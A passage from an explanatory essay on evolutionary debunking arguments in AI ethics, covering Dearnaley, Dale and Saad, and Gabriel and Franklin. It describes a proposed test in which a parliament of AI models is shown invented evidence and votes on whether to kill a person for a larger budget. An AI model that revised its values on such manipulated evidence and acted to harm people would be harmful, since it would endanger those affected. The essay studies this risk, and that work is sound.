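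The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI systems could matter morally. Dearnaley argues that moral concern evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, so extending it to something we built is a mistake, and dangerous if the system is more capable than we are. One critic answered that any sentient being's suffering matters, and that we could store such a system safely until we knew how to treat it. Dale and Saad would use the same kind of history to reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Dearnaley's. They argue that if people exclude digital minds only because our ancestors never had the chance to cooperate with any, the exclusion might well be debunked, since it wouldn't reflect any truth about moral inferiority. Both sides could accept the same account of where the exclusion came from, but Dearnaley counts that origin in its favour, while Dale and Saad would count it against.

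Dale and Saad mainly argue that developers can't avoid debunking arguments by choosing a different target for alignment. If AI systems should follow human preferences, people may prefer that the systems take such arguments into account. If a vote should decide, the arguments may affect whose preferences count or which voting procedure is fair. Constructivism doesn't fully avoid the arguments either. Suppose moral facts are whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection. If someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong would drop that belief on learning how it evolved, then evidence about its evolution is evidence against it.

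Dale and Saad think a powerful AI system should err on the side of changing its values too little, because people can correct a delay but may be unable to correct a catastrophe. They suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement. In one proposed test, the members would see invented evidence that people came to believe premature death is bad through a process unconnected with moral truth. They would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. If each of three members had a 10% chance of voting to kill, and their errors were independent, all three would do so once in 1,000 votes. But Dale and Saad's illustration uses three copies of one language model, each trained further to respond like a person with a different outlook. Copies may make the same mistakes, so the real risk could be much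 closer to 10%. Dale and Saad also accept that the approach is unsuitable where hesitation is dangerous, as in motorway driving.

In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin start from contractualism and recommend choosing principles for AI through impartial deliberation, which would avoid rewarding whoever has the most bargaining power. But impartiality is itself a moral requirement, and a history of successful bargains wouldn't establish it.

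### Facts and justification

Better evidence could resolve some of these disagreements but not others.

| Disagreement | Could evidence settle it? |
|---|---|
| Which rules keep people cooperating | Yes |
| Whether people can sustain a morality that includes outsiders | Yes |
| How far evolution shaped what people believe is right | Partly, because realists also cite moral truths as causes |
| Whether helping people cooperate makes a rule right | No |
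| Whose interests count | No |
| Whether a belief needs new support once we know its origin | No |

Suppose researchers followed a thousand market stalls and found that partnerships lasted twice as long when people divided the surplus by hours. Ana and Ben would have a good reason to write that rule into next season's contract, because they both want the stall to last. Such evidence can also count against a definition of fairness if it shows that people can't live by it. But Ana could accept every finding and still say that the rule is unfair to her, since it lets Ben keep the $130 he could have made alone with a stove he was lucky to have. To answer her, Ben would need an argument about whether people are entitled to the benefits of luck.
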